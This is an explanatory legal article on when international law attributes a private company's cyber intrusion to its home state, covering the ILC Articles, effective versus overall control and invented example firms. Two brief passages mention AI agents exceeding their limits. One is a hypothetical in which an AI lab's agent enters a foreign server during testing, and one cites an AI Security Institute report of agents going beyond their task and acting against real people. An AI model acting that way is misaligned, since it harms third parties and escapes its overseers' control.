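# When other governments treat a private company's cyber intrusion as an act of its home state

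## What it means to attribute a private intrusion to a state

State responsibility is the branch of international law that covers when one state must answer to another for a wrong. Its rules on attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's own. The conduct of a soldier or a ministry is usually easy to attribute, but a private company's is harder. The question arises often in cyber operations because a company can break into computers abroad without any government's help. Schmitt and Watts (2016) argued in *Beyond State-Centrism* that private actors could match states in cyber operations and sometimes outdo them.

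Suppose a security firm headquartered in state A enters a server in state B without permission and copies some files, but damages nothing. The firm says that thieves had stolen the files from one of its clients and that it was only looking for them. This intrusion is a hack-back, in which a victim, or someone working for the victim, enters another party's computers to investigate, recover data or disrupt an attacker. State A, which hosts and regulates the firm, is the home state, and state B is the injured state.

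### Three kinds of attribution

B's government will want to know who carried out the intrusion, whether to blame A for it, and whether the law treats it as A's own act. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, calls these technical, political and legal attribution. In technical attribution, investigators use forensic tools to identify the machines, people or organisation responsible from the operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame a state, in public or in private, and it often rests on intelligence or on a judgment about the other side's interests. Legal attribution is the finding that the conduct counts as the state's own act under international law.

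Technical, legal and political attribution can each succeed while the others fail. Suppose state B's investigators trace the intrusion to the firm's office in state A, and even to the employee at the keyboard, but find no tie between the firm and A's government. The technical work is complete, but B has no evidence for legally attributing the intrusion to A, and its ministers may see no reason to accuse A of anything.

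If the firm hid its involvement and investigators can trace the intrusion only to a rented server in a third country, B's foreign minister can still accuse A, based on an intelligence assessment or a long quarrel between the two governments. The accusation may have serious diplomatic effects, but it does not identify the intruder or make the intrusion A's act.

Or suppose investigators again cannot trace the intrusion to a particular company, but someone leaks an order in which A's interior ministry tells a contractor, whose name is blacked out, to obtain the files that were taken. An intrusion carried out on a state's instructions is the state's act, so B has a good legal case without knowing which company did the work. But B may still choose to say nothing, perhaps because it is in trade talks with A.

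The distinction matters most when B wants to retaliate. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, by which an injured state tries to make the responsible state comply with the law. Chen and colleagues point out that a political accusation alone can never justify one, because there must first be a wrongful act that the law attributes to the state. B may therefore recall its ambassador on mere suspicion, since doing so is lawful anyway, but it needs more than suspicion to suspend its treaty obligations to A.

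Automation makes attribution harder. Chen and colleagues warn that software that carries out an operation with little or no human direction obscures the human decision that lawyers have traditionally looked for before holding a state responsible.

### The second element: breach

B has to show a breach as well as attribution. The usual statement of the rules is the ILC Articles, which the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, finished in 2001. Under the articles, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits (International Law Commission, 2001). A state commits such an act when conduct, whether an action or a failure to act, is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. Whether the act is wrongful depends only on international law, so A could not defend itself by showing that its own statutes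 allowed the firm's conduct.

If A did order the intrusion, one obligation it may have breached is the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Schmitt and Watts say an operation must meet two requirements to breach that ban. It must be coercive, meaning that it pushes a state into a choice it would not otherwise make, and it must bear on matters the state is free to decide for itself, such as its elections or its economic system. Copying files from a company's server meets neither requirement. They say the same of the hack of Sony, the film and electronics company, and of most operations against companies.

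The remaining possible breach is of sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, but governments disagree about what the rule is. In a 2021 statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2021)*, the British government accepted sovereignty as a general principle but said it creates no prohibition on cyber conduct beyond the ban on intervention. (CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia that collects such statements.) Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, repeated the view in a 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*. On the British view, A's quiet copying of files does not breach international law.

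The American position is more permissive. Visek (2025), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, cites a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, who said that remote operations on devices in another country are not in themselves a violation, particularly where their effects are trivial or nil. He added that government lawyers were still studying where the line falls. Canada's 2022 statement, also in the CCDCOE collection, sets the threshold at significant harmful effects and rejects the view that remote activity on foreign infrastructure is enough. The Czech Republic, in the same collection, lists operations by their effects, starting with those that kill, injure or cause significant physical damage. The list covers only operations "attributable to another State", so it includes both elements of a wrongful act, attribution and breach.

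The African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure on another state's territory as unlawful, even if it causes no harm. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) quotes and supports this position. China Daily's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024), which is not an official government position, likewise states that no country may enter another's cyber infrastructure without permission.

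Scholars have not closed the gap. According to Schmitt and Watts, the first *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a guide to the law of cyber warfare, records agreement among its experts only that an operation violates sovereignty when it causes damage. The experts reached no consensus on malware that only collects information. Schmitt and Watts would also count operations that alter or destroy data or cause a loss of function that needs repair. They consider it uncertain whether extracting a company's data, as happened on B's server, violates sovereignty.

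A state violates another state's sovereignty when it uses a cyber operation to do police work there without consent, even if the operation causes no damage, because it takes over a function that belongs to the local government. B would therefore have a much stronger argument that A violated its sovereignty if A's police had sent the firm to collect evidence than if A's spies had sent it to read the files.

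No general treaty bans espionage, and international lawyers have traditionally regarded it as unregulated in peacetime. The second edition of the manual, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, holds that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method may be, as CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* explains. A majority of the manual's experts thought that calling an operation espionage does not make it lawful, while a minority thought that espionage excuses some operations that would otherwise be illegal. Most of the experts also required some harmful effect on the target state's territory to find a violation of sovereignty. The African Union rejects that requirement, as does *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), which argues that a state violates sovereignty by targeting data on servers in another state's territory, whatever the consequences.

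So the same act, by the same firm on the same orders, is a breach under one reading of the law and lawful under another. More governments are saying which reading they prefer. By July 2026 over 100 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace, alone or as part of a bloc, according to *EU Statement*, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) delivered at the United Nations. These views also constrain governments in practice, because a state that has spent years defending its own agencies' quiet intrusions will have trouble denouncing the same conduct by a foreign firm.

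### Why a company's act is normally its own

If the firm instead acted without orders from A, and A's officials learned about the intrusion from the newspapers, the general rule is that the intrusion is not A's act. The International Law Commission acknowledges in its commentary that the law could have attributed to a state everything done by its nationals, its residents and the companies incorporated there. The Commission rejects that approach because it thinks responsibility should attach to conduct that involves the state as an organisation, and because people who act on their own account, without prompting from a public authority, should count as autonomous.

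The commentary traces the rule to the Tellini case of 1923, in which gunmen on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations put the legal questions to a commission of jurists, who answered that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. Under that rule, the state is responsible for its own neglect, and the killing is never treated as the state's act. The duty to take such measures is now called due diligence.

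Schmitt and Watts reason that because only states can violate sovereignty, a private cyber operation does not violate it, however destructive, unless some rule attributes the operation to a state. If a firm acting alone wrecked a hospital network in B, the attack would be a serious crime, but B would have no claim that A had violated its sovereignty.

There are exceptions. A state is responsible for the acts of a company that is in effect part of its government, uses public power the law has given it, or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state is also responsible for a private act that it later adopts as its own. These exceptions don't cover every cyber proxy, a term for a non-state actor that conducts cyber operations to a state's benefit, with its direction, support or tolerance. A group that a state merely tolerates can therefore be a proxy without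 its operations counting as the state's acts.

Space law takes the opposite approach. Under Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty*, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. They must also authorise and continuously supervise private activities there. On the traditional reading, a state is responsible for its companies' satellites much as it is for its own.

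Jack Wright Nelson's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) traces the clause to the Soviet Union, which had at first wanted to keep private business out of space altogether. The American draft had no such clause, but the American delegate accepted the Soviet text with one small change of wording. Soviet lawyers explained that each country could decide for itself whether to let companies into space, but that other states should be able to deal with a state and not with businessmen.

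Some scholars read Article VI more narrowly. Curtis Schmeichel argued in 2010 that "national activities" means the activities of the nation, so a private launch counts only if the ordinary rules already attribute it to the state. Nelson accepts that both readings are arguable but expects them to produce similar results. A state cannot lawfully authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, and if the state misses a violation by the company, other states can accuse it of failing to supervise.

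Under a clause like Article VI, as traditionally read, B could attribute the intrusion to A simply because the firm was A's, without looking for instructions or control. No such treaty exists for cyberspace. The ILC Articles leave room for special rules of attribution in particular fields, but whether any exist for cyber operations remains contested, as Chen and colleagues note. The difference between space and cyberspace is probably partly practical. A rocket went up about every 28 hours in 2025, and a government can license all of its own country's launches, but not every connection that leaves its territory.

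### How much weight the texts carry

The ILC Articles are a text by the International Law Commission, not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001, and its legal committee has discussed ever since whether to turn them into a convention. The latest round ended in November 2025 with a draft resolution that commends the articles to governments and postpones the question until 2028, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. Supporters of a convention want more legal certainty and a procedure for settling disputes. Opponents fear that negotiations would upset a balance that works, and several say the articles already largely reflect customary law.

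The articles get their force from customary international law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it and binds them without a treaty. Chen and colleagues find wide agreement that Articles 4 to 11, the rules on attribution, have this status. They cite the International Court of Justice's repeated endorsement of the rules and UN compilations that list 163 cases citing the articles between 2001 and January 2016, and more than 80 in each of three later updates. Those figures cover the articles as a whole, and some delegations observed in 2025 that courts cite certain provisions much less than others. The African Union has expressly accepted the articles' attribution rules for cyber operations, unless more specific ones emerge, in a passage that CCDCOE's *Scenario 02* quotes. Much existing practice would weigh against a government that argued for a quite different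 test.

*Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* has considerably less authority. NATO's cyber defence centre invited the experts who wrote it, but they acted in a personal capacity. Schmitt presents the book as their opinion of the law as it stood in June 2016, not as the view of NATO or any state. The experts had to agree unanimously on each rule, and the commentary records where they differed. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations commented unofficially on the drafts. A rule in the manual still binds a state only so far as it describes customary law correctly. The African Union can therefore reject the majority's view on espionage without breaking any law, and B's lawyers would cite the manual for its arguments and the ILC Articles for the rule.

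### What turns on the answer

The answer determines whom B can hold responsible and how. If the intrusion was A's act and breached an obligation, B can demand that A stop and make full reparation for the injury, and it may take countermeasures if A refuses. Otherwise, B has a criminal case against a foreign company. It can investigate, ask A for help, and complain if A does nothing.

Attributing a company's intrusion to its home state makes that state responsible for the intrusion itself, rather than only for its own failure to take reasonable steps against it. A government that likes what its companies do abroad therefore has good reason to stay separate from them, at least formally.

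Although the firm cannot violate B's sovereignty, it can break B's criminal law, which will usually forbid this kind of entry even where international law does not. Schmitt and Watts observe that the firm may also have broken the law of its own country and of any country from which it launched the operation. If the intrusion turns out to be A's act, A is responsible too, but that does not by itself remove the firm's liability.

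## When a company counts as part of the government

B does not always have to prove that an official in A ordered the intrusion. If the firm is a state organ, meaning part of the state, its conduct is A's conduct even if no minister knew about it. The same is true if the firm is outside the state but was using governmental authority, public power that A's law had given it. Articles 4 and 5 of the ILC Articles contain these rules, whose conditions few companies meet. Article 7 extends the rules to organs and empowered bodies that disobey orders.

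### Organs of the state

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) applies this to courts, parliaments and ministries, and to mayors and local police as well as national leaders. A federal government is also responsible for what its provinces do, even where its constitution gives it no power to make them comply with international law. Military cyber commands and intelligence agencies are clear examples in cyber operations, and Chen and colleagues list US Cyber Command and Britain's GCHQ among them.

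If A's own law makes the firm an organ of the state, B needs no further argument to treat it as part of A's government. But A cannot avoid responsibility just by not giving the firm that status in its law. Article 4 says that organs "include" bodies with that status in domestic law, and the International Law Commission explains that this word prevents a state from disowning a body that really does act as its organ. In some countries, for example, the police are legally independent of the executive, but they are still organs under international law.

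A company with no official status can still count as part of the government, but the International Court of Justice requires it to be completely dependent on the state, a mere instrument with no real autonomy. The test comes from a 1986 case about the contras, rebels whom the United States financed and supported against the government of Nicaragua. The court found that even heavy American subsidies did not prove control "in all fields", and it refused to treat the contras as part of the American state.

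In 2007 the court applied the test to the Bosnian Serb army, which had carried out the massacre at Srebrenica. The government in Belgrade had paid some of the army's officers and given it support it needed to conduct its most important operations. The court did not consider this complete dependence, noting that the Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which showed that they had some real, if limited, independence.

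The test is so strict because once a body counts as an organ, everything it does in that role is the state's act, and the injured state no longer has to connect the government to each operation. Chen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a government puts a private security company and several public institutions into one emergency team and keeps full authority over everything the team does. The team might then be an organ, even if no law recognises it. The company's other business would not be attributed to the state.

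A state organ can also act through software. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that when a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, Article 4 already attributes the result to the state, whoever or whatever carried out the action. The victim state would not need to find a human who chose the target or show that the home state controlled that particular operation.

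### Why state ownership is not enough

A bank, airline or phone company is not a state organ merely because a government owns it. The International Law Commission starts from the principle that international law generally respects the separate legal identity of companies, except where a company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. The same principle applies to companies that the state founded, even by a special law.

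The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981 to settle disputes after the Iranian revolution, applied this principle when a state-owned oil company seized property. There was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure, and the tribunal did not attribute it to Iran. In other cases it did attribute a company's conduct to the state, because the company was exercising public powers or the state was using its ownership to obtain a particular result.

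This rule mainly protects states from responsibility for what ordinary businesses do on their own initiative. Without it, a state would be responsible for more business conduct simply because it owned more companies. A government would probably not escape responsibility by putting its spies on the payroll of a company it owns. A company that exists only to do a ministry's spying would be unlikely to show any real autonomy, and a government that uses its shares to order an intrusion is responsible for that intrusion anyway.

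### Companies that hold public power

Article 5 covers a company that is not a state organ but is empowered by the state's law to exercise governmental authority, provided it was acting in that capacity at the time. The International Law Commission gives the example of a private security firm whose guards detain and discipline prisoners. According to the legal scholar Maddocks, the rule is meant to stop a state from avoiding responsibility by outsourcing work that its own organs used to do.

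Under Article 5, the body can be a public corporation, a semi-public agency or, in special cases, a private company. Neither its ownership nor its freedom from executive control determines whether it qualifies. The state does not have to control the conduct, so Article 5 can cover a firm that makes all of its own operational decisions. This makes the article useful to an injured state, which may be able to read the other state's statutes but will rarely see its secret orders.

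The power must also come from the state's law. Chen and colleagues accept a statute, an executive order or a contract as the source. The International Law Commission adds that the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority. A general law allowing people to defend themselves does not qualify, which matters for laws licensing hack-back. Ordinary business regulation does not qualify either, so a permit to operate a phone network does not make the operator a public authority.

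The power must also be governmental. For example, states sometimes let airlines carry out immigration or quarantine checks. In another case before the Iran-United States tribunal, an Iranian foundation held property for charity but could also identify property for the state to seize. The tribunal treated the foundation as a public body, and the International Law Commission thinks Article 5 would have covered its handling of the property in any event.

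Finally, the company must be using that power when it commits the act in question. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. An arrest by the railway's officers is an act of the state, but a ticket sale is not.

### What counts as governmental in cyberspace

Nobody has settled which cyber tasks are governmental. The International Law Commission did not try to define "governmental", because the answer depends partly on a society's history and traditions. It suggests looking at what the powers are, how and for what purposes the state confers them, and how far the body that holds them must account to the government for their use. Policing is a fairly safe example of a governmental task. Germany told the organisers of a 1930 conference on codifying international law that it makes no difference whether a state polices an area itself or entrusts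 the job to an autonomous body. Defending computer networks has no comparable tradition as a governmental task, and companies have always defended their own.

Governments' recent statements give little guidance. In the positions reproduced in CCDCOE's *Attribution*, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany all treat the acts of bodies exercising governmental authority as acts of the state, but none says which cyber tasks would count as exercising that authority. Ireland does not mention such bodies in its list of the main routes to attribution, although it does not claim that the list is complete.

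Chen and colleagues suggest borrowing a distinction from the law of immunity, which determines when one state's courts may hear a case against another state. Courts applying that law distinguish a state's sovereign acts, such as policing its border, from acts any business might perform, such as buying office furniture. On this approach, Article 5 covers a company only when it uses the state's sovereign powers. They acknowledge that the line is not always clear in practice.

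It is also disputed whether the distinction between commercial and governmental acts belongs in the law of state responsibility. *Can Acta Jure Gestionis Be Attributable to the State?*, whose title uses the Latin term for a state's commercial acts, describes the distinction as seemingly alien to that law, though recent practice has used it to exclude commercial acts from Article 5. The distinction plainly has no place under Article 4, because the International Law Commission says that an organ's conduct is the state's act even when it is commercial.

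The distinction between commercial and governmental activity may not settle much for intrusions. Breaking into a server is neither a normal commercial transaction nor something only governments do. The classification depends on the task the intrusion was part of, and lawyers can describe the same task either way. For example, keeping foreign hackers out of a power grid is a service that security firms sell every day, but it is also national defence, at least when the government is paying.

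Chen and colleagues lean towards the broader view. They include private firms that a state contracts for national cyber defence, and internet providers that the law requires to carry out surveillance. They give weight both to whether a power is coercive or regulatory and to whether it involves sensitive national interests. A stricter test is whether the firm can now do something it could not do before. A contract to watch a ministry's network for malware gives a firm only powers that a private client could also have given it, however sensitive the network.

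The stricter reading fits the International Law Commission's commentary better, since the commentary describes Article 5 as "a narrow category" and requires a specific grant of public authority. Its weakness is that a state could hand much of its cyber defence to companies and then say that they were only selling a service. This problem is limited, because when a state instructs a company to carry out a particular intrusion, the intrusion can be attributed to the state on the basis of those instructions, whether or not the work was governmental.

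### When the body goes beyond its instructions

If the firm was an organ or held public power, and was acting in its official capacity, Article 7 makes the intrusion A's act even if A's government had told the firm to stay out of foreign servers. A cannot avoid this by citing its own law or orders, and it makes no difference if other parts of the government disown the intrusion. Outsiders usually have no practical way to prove whether an agent acted on orders, as Spain argued in an 1898 diplomatic note that the International Law Commission quotes, and this is at least as true of computer operators as it was of soldiers.

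In Caire, the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen and, when they failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that they had only because of it. Their motive did not make the killing private. An act is private when it has no connection to the official's function, which is why Chen and colleagues would not attribute to a state the crimes that a cyber official commits purely for personal gain.

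The use of government equipment is therefore relevant but not decisive. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* explains that launching an operation partly from a state's own infrastructure is not enough on its own to attribute the operation to that state, because an outsider may have taken over the machines.

Germany goes into more detail than most governments. Its position, as reproduced by CCDCOE, is that attribution also holds when only part of a cyber operation exceeds the body's authority, so a state could not accept responsibility for the authorised part and disclaim the rest. Article 7 would also be the natural starting point when a public body's software acts beyond what it was meant to do. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a case in which agents run by the institute went beyond their task and acted against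 real people.

Article 7 does not apply to private actors who merely take instructions from a state. Suppose A's intelligence service asks a hacker to copy one file from a server in B, and the hacker copies it and then wipes the server. The copying is A's act, but the wiping probably is not, because according to Chen and colleagues, conduct beyond the instructions is not attributable to the state. The International Law Commission is a little less categorical. It asks whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it, and it would still hold the state responsible if the state had effective control of that specific operation. If a military officer had done the same job, A would be responsible for both acts.

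### Four invented firms

Suppose state A owns 80 percent of a telecom company that has its own board and millions of paying customers. The company's staff break into a rival's network in state B and copy the prices in a confidential bid to help the company win the contract. The intrusion is not an act of A. The company is not an organ of A, because ownership does not show complete dependence. The company may well hold public powers, such as a legal duty to intercept calls for the police, but it does not exercise them when it spies on a rival's bid, just as a railway with police powers does not exercise them when it sells a ticket.

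The result would be different if A's finance ministry had used its shares to make the board approve the break-in, because B could then attribute it to A. It would also be different if A ran its phone network as a government department, because the department's spying would be A's act even though the purpose was commercial. It is slightly odd that so much depends on how A has organised its phone service, but that follows from treating companies as separate from their owners.

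A firm that runs a national incident-response team, which coordinates the response to serious cyber attacks, is a closer case. Suppose A's law appoints the firm and lets it order network operators to disconnect infected machines. During an attack on A's hospitals, the firm enters a server in B and shuts down the program directing the attack. The intrusion is probably A's act. The power to give binding orders to other companies is governmental even on the strict reading, and the firm was dealing with a national emergency in its official role. If the law limits the firm to networks inside A, Article 7 prevents A from using that limit as a defence.

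A could reply that the firm was not using its public power, because a power to disconnect machines at home is quite different from a power to break into them abroad. This reply has some force, but it would be stronger if the firm had entered the server for a paying client. It would be much stronger if the law gave the team only a name and a budget for publishing warnings, because many companies publish warnings, and doing so for the government does not make their later break-ins governmental.

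B's case against A is strongest when the contractor is executing a police warrant. For example, a court in A authorises a search of a suspect's email, and the police hire a forensics firm to search a server in B without B's consent. Searching private correspondence under a court order is governmental on any view, so Article 5 applies if A's law lets the police delegate the search. If the law reserves searches for police officers, there may be no valid grant of power, but the intrusion is still A's act because the firm was acting on police instructions. B also has a good argument that A breached international law, since the search is police work on B's territory.

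The choice between those grounds matters if the contractor copies ten accounts when the warrant names one. Under Articles 5 and 7 together, A is responsible for all ten. If B can rely only on the instructions, A can argue that copying the other nine clearly went beyond the job. A contractor's employee who kept the password and logged in a month later to steal from the suspect would be acting privately under either ground.

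The last company is an AI lab that earns 40 percent of its revenue from A's defence ministry. While the lab is testing a new product, one of its AI agents, a model that carries out long tasks with little human direction, gets into a server in B. The intrusion is not A's act. The lab would suffer if the ministry left, but it has other customers and chooses what to build. The contras relied on the United States much more heavily, and that did not make them an American organ. The contract does not bring the lab under Article 5 either, because selling software to an army is different from exercising the army's powers. Even if part of the contract gave the lab such powers, it was not using them when it tested a commercial product.

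Whether the intrusion counted as A's act would depend much more on the lab's work than on the size of its contract. If the ministry hired the lab to break into foreign networks on its behalf, under a law authorising the lab to do so, B could rely on Article 5 as well as on the ministry's instructions. If A's cyber command ran the lab's model itself, the intrusion would be the act of a state organ under Article 4, and the lab would be its supplier. B's investigators would therefore need to find out who was operating the agent and for what task, which they could not learn from the lab's published revenue.

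## When a company acts on a state's instructions or under its control

Most contractors that break into foreign networks are neither state organs nor holders of governmental authority, so a case against their home state usually rests on what its officials told them to do or how closely those officials controlled the work. Article 8 of the ILC Articles attributes conduct to a state if it instructed, directed or controlled whoever carried it out, whether individuals, a company or a group with no legal existence.

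The International Court of Justice (2007) accepts Article 8 as customary law and distinguishes it from the rule on organs. A contractor that follows A's orders does not become part of A's government. A is responsible because of what its own officials did, so its responsibility covers only the operations they ordered or controlled. If the same firm breaks into one server on A's orders and another for itself, only the first intrusion is A's act.

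### Whether Article 8 contains three tests or two

The International Law Commission treats instructions, direction and control as alternatives. B needs to prove only one of them, but it must relate to the specific conduct B is complaining about. Chen and colleagues agree that each term describes a different relationship. Instructions are the simplest: an official orders or requests something, and the firm does it. The instructions don't have to be detailed. If A's intelligence service asks for a ministry's emails and leaves the method to the firm, the intrusion is still traceable to the request.

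Direction implies a continuing relationship in which the state leads and guides the work without giving express orders. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was a long-term project, so Chen and colleagues suggest it could be an example if anyone ever proves which state was behind it. Control is power over how an operation runs, and nearly all the litigation has been about how much control a state must have.

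Shrivastava (2022), in *Error 404*, counts only two tests, because most international courts have used "direction" and "control" interchangeably. The difference between direction and control probably matters little in practice, since officials who guide an operation closely enough to direct it will usually control it too. The distinction between instructions and control matters more, because if B can show that A asked for the intrusion, B does not also have to show that A could supervise the firm or stop it.

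### Nicaragua and the contras

The leading case on control is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for the contras. The court dealt separately with the contras and with a group of Latin American operatives paid by the CIA. In 1983 and 1984 the operatives blew up an oil pipeline, destroyed five storage tanks in an attack on the port of Corinto, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. The CIA supplied a mother ship, and the American government supplied speedboats, guns and ammunition. A former contra leader testified that the CIA told the contras to claim responsibility for some of these attacks, although the contras had played no part in them.

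The court attributed the attacks to the United States because US agents had helped to plan, direct, support and carry them out, although nobody proved that American soldiers took a direct part. It did not attribute an air raid on Managua airport to the United States. The rebels who claimed responsibility for that raid had reportedly bought the aircraft from the CIA, but there was no evidence that the CIA had planned the raid.

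The contras were a much larger force and, according to press reports, grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. The court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised their main group, and that some operations were planned at least in close collaboration with American advisers. Nicaragua wanted the United States held responsible for killings, kidnappings and torture by the contras. The court refused because the contras could well have committed such acts without American control.

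The court held that American participation, "even if preponderant or decisive", in financing and training the contras, selecting their targets and planning their campaign was not enough to attribute their abuses to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. Nicaragua had argued that the United States must have set the timing of the contras' offensives, because each one followed new American funding. The court accepted that the contras could not attack until they had funds, but said this did not prove that the United States had paid for, or planned, any particular attack.

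As Shrivastava notes, the United States breached the ban on intervention by supporting the contras, even though their abuses were not legally its own acts. A state that finances hackers could likewise break the law by financing them, whether or not it controls what they do.

The case is an imperfect guide to intrusions because the disputed wrongs were atrocities committed during military operations. A government can help choose a village as a target without choosing to have prisoners killed there. In an intrusion, the alleged wrong is the entry into the server itself, so a government that picks the server and asks a firm to get in has chosen the wrongful act.

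### Tadić and overall control

Thirteen years later, another court set a lower threshold. The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had tried Duško Tadić over the persecution of non-Serb civilians around the Bosnian town of Prijedor in 1992. Some of the charges could succeed only if the war was international, so the appeals judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces had been acting for the government in Belgrade. The ICTY (1999) held that this was the same question as attribution in the law of state responsibility, and that effective control was the wrong test for organised armed groups.

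The judges kept a strict rule for individuals and unorganised groups. If a state hires someone to blow up a foreign power station, the claimant must show that the state gave specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. For an organised group, the judges required only that the state have overall control of the group as a whole, because members normally follow the group's leaders and rules.

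According to CCDCOE, a state has overall control of a group only if it both provides support, such as money, training or equipment, and helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's operations. Once this test is met, the state is responsible for what the group does, including acts the state never requested or had forbidden. The ICTY compared this with a state's responsibility for soldiers who disobey orders.

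It argued mainly from the purpose of attribution, which is to stop states from acting through private people and then disowning them. It also relied on earlier decisions, but these support the test less well than the judges suggested. In one, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible when revolutionary guards forced Americans out of the country in 1979, without asking whether the new government had ordered this. But the guards were policing the streets and running airport checks in the absence of the official authorities, a situation covered by a separate attribution rule, Article 9. Another decision, by the European Court of Human Rights, concerned Turkey's control over the authorities of northern Cyprus, a local administration rather than an armed group.

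### Bosnia v. Serbia

In its judgment on Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims in July 1995, the International Court of Justice found that those forces were not an organ of the Yugoslav state. It then considered whether Belgrade had instructed or controlled them. Bosnia argued that because genocide consists of many separate acts, the court should look at control over the whole campaign. The court disagreed, holding that the rules of attribution do not vary with the gravity of the wrong unless a special rule provides for it. Bosnia therefore had to prove instructions or effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred.

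A long Dutch inquiry had concluded that Belgrade knew of the planned attack on Srebrenica, but it found nothing to suggest that Yugoslav soldiers or security agents helped prepare the executions. A CIA study also found no basis for implicating Belgrade's forces in the massacres. The court concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without Belgrade's instructions or effective control. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, but not for the genocide itself (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*).

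The court gave three reasons for rejecting overall control as a test of attribution. First, the ICTY tried individuals and had not needed to rule on state responsibility. Second, the state involvement that makes a war international can differ from the involvement that makes a particular act attributable to the state, so overall control might suit only the first purpose. Third, a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and overall control stretched that principle "almost to breaking point".

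The last reason is the most important, because it would apply whichever court had proposed the test. It is also the one the ICTY's supporters dispute, because they think a group under a state's general control is acting for that state. When the court explained why it rejected the test, it did not discuss the earlier decisions the ICTY had cited. Chen and colleagues nevertheless find that most case law and scholarship keeps effective control as the threshold, while a minority of scholars and institutions prefer overall control for organised groups.

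### One contractor under both tests

Suppose a contractor in state A specialises in breaking into foreign networks. It has managers, teams and rules, so it is organised. But the ICTY devised the overall control test for military and paramilitary groups, so applying it to a company would already extend it. Assume a court is willing to extend it that way.

At first, state A's intelligence service pays the contractor an annual grant and asks for nothing specific in return. If the contractor then breaks into a server in state B, A's involvement meets neither the effective control test nor the overall control test. The Dutch government says explicitly that a financial contribution is not enough for effective control, and funding without any part in planning is not enough for overall control.

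Next, the service gives the contractor hacking tools and access to rented servers. The contractor is now better equipped, like the rebels who reportedly bought their aircraft from the CIA, but the result is the same because the contractor still decides for itself whom to attack.

The service then sends a list of ten organisations in B that interest it. Overall control is arguably met for the first time, because the service now helps to plan the work it supports, though a single list with no follow-up would be thin evidence of this. Effective control is not met, because the contractor still decides whether, when and how to attack each target. Whether the list is an instruction depends on the message that came with it. If the service wrote that these were its priorities for the year, the list is only guidance, but if it asked the contractor to get into all ten, it gave an instruction. Article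 8 would then cover those ten intrusions, and B would not need to prove control.

After a few months, the service and the contractor set up a shared operations room, where intelligence officers supply information and agree each week's plans with the contractor's staff. This clearly meets the overall control test. The effective control test, according to Chen and colleagues, requires control of the specific operation from beginning to end, including the power to stop it. A has effective control if every intrusion needs an officer's approval and an officer can stop it once it is under way. If the officers advise and watch, their role is closer to that of the Americans who helped plan contra operations.

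Finally, an officer orders the contractor to copy a particular file from a server in B. The intrusion is A's act under any reading of Article 8. An instruction is sufficient by itself, and would be enough here even if the service had never supplied money, tools or a room.

The choice of test matters most for intrusions that nobody in the government ordered. Suppose the contractor breaks into a hospital in B to practise a new technique, without telling the officers in the operations room. Under the overall control test, the intrusion is A's act because A is responsible for the contractor's activities in general, while under the effective control test it is A's act only if B can show that A controlled that intrusion too. B would also find overall control easier to prove, because evidence of the general relationship, such as a leaked contract and a seating plan, could support a claim about many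 intrusions.

Conduct that clearly goes beyond a private contractor's instructions is normally not the state's act, but the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia would sometimes attribute it to the state anyway. In its view, a state that asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat is responsible if the detective mistreats the diplomat. The International Law Commission, by contrast, says that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully.

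### What governments have said about the test

A few governments have expressly adopted the effective control test for cyber operations. In the positions CCDCOE reproduces, Brazil says the injured state must prove that the other state had "effective control" over the operations, and adds that the technical difficulty of tracing them "must not serve as a justification to lower the bar". The Netherlands calls the threshold high. Norway requires direct instructions, direction or effective control, and says that any difficulty in establishing these lies in the evidence, not in unclear law. Ireland cites the Nicaragua and Srebrenica judgments for the test.

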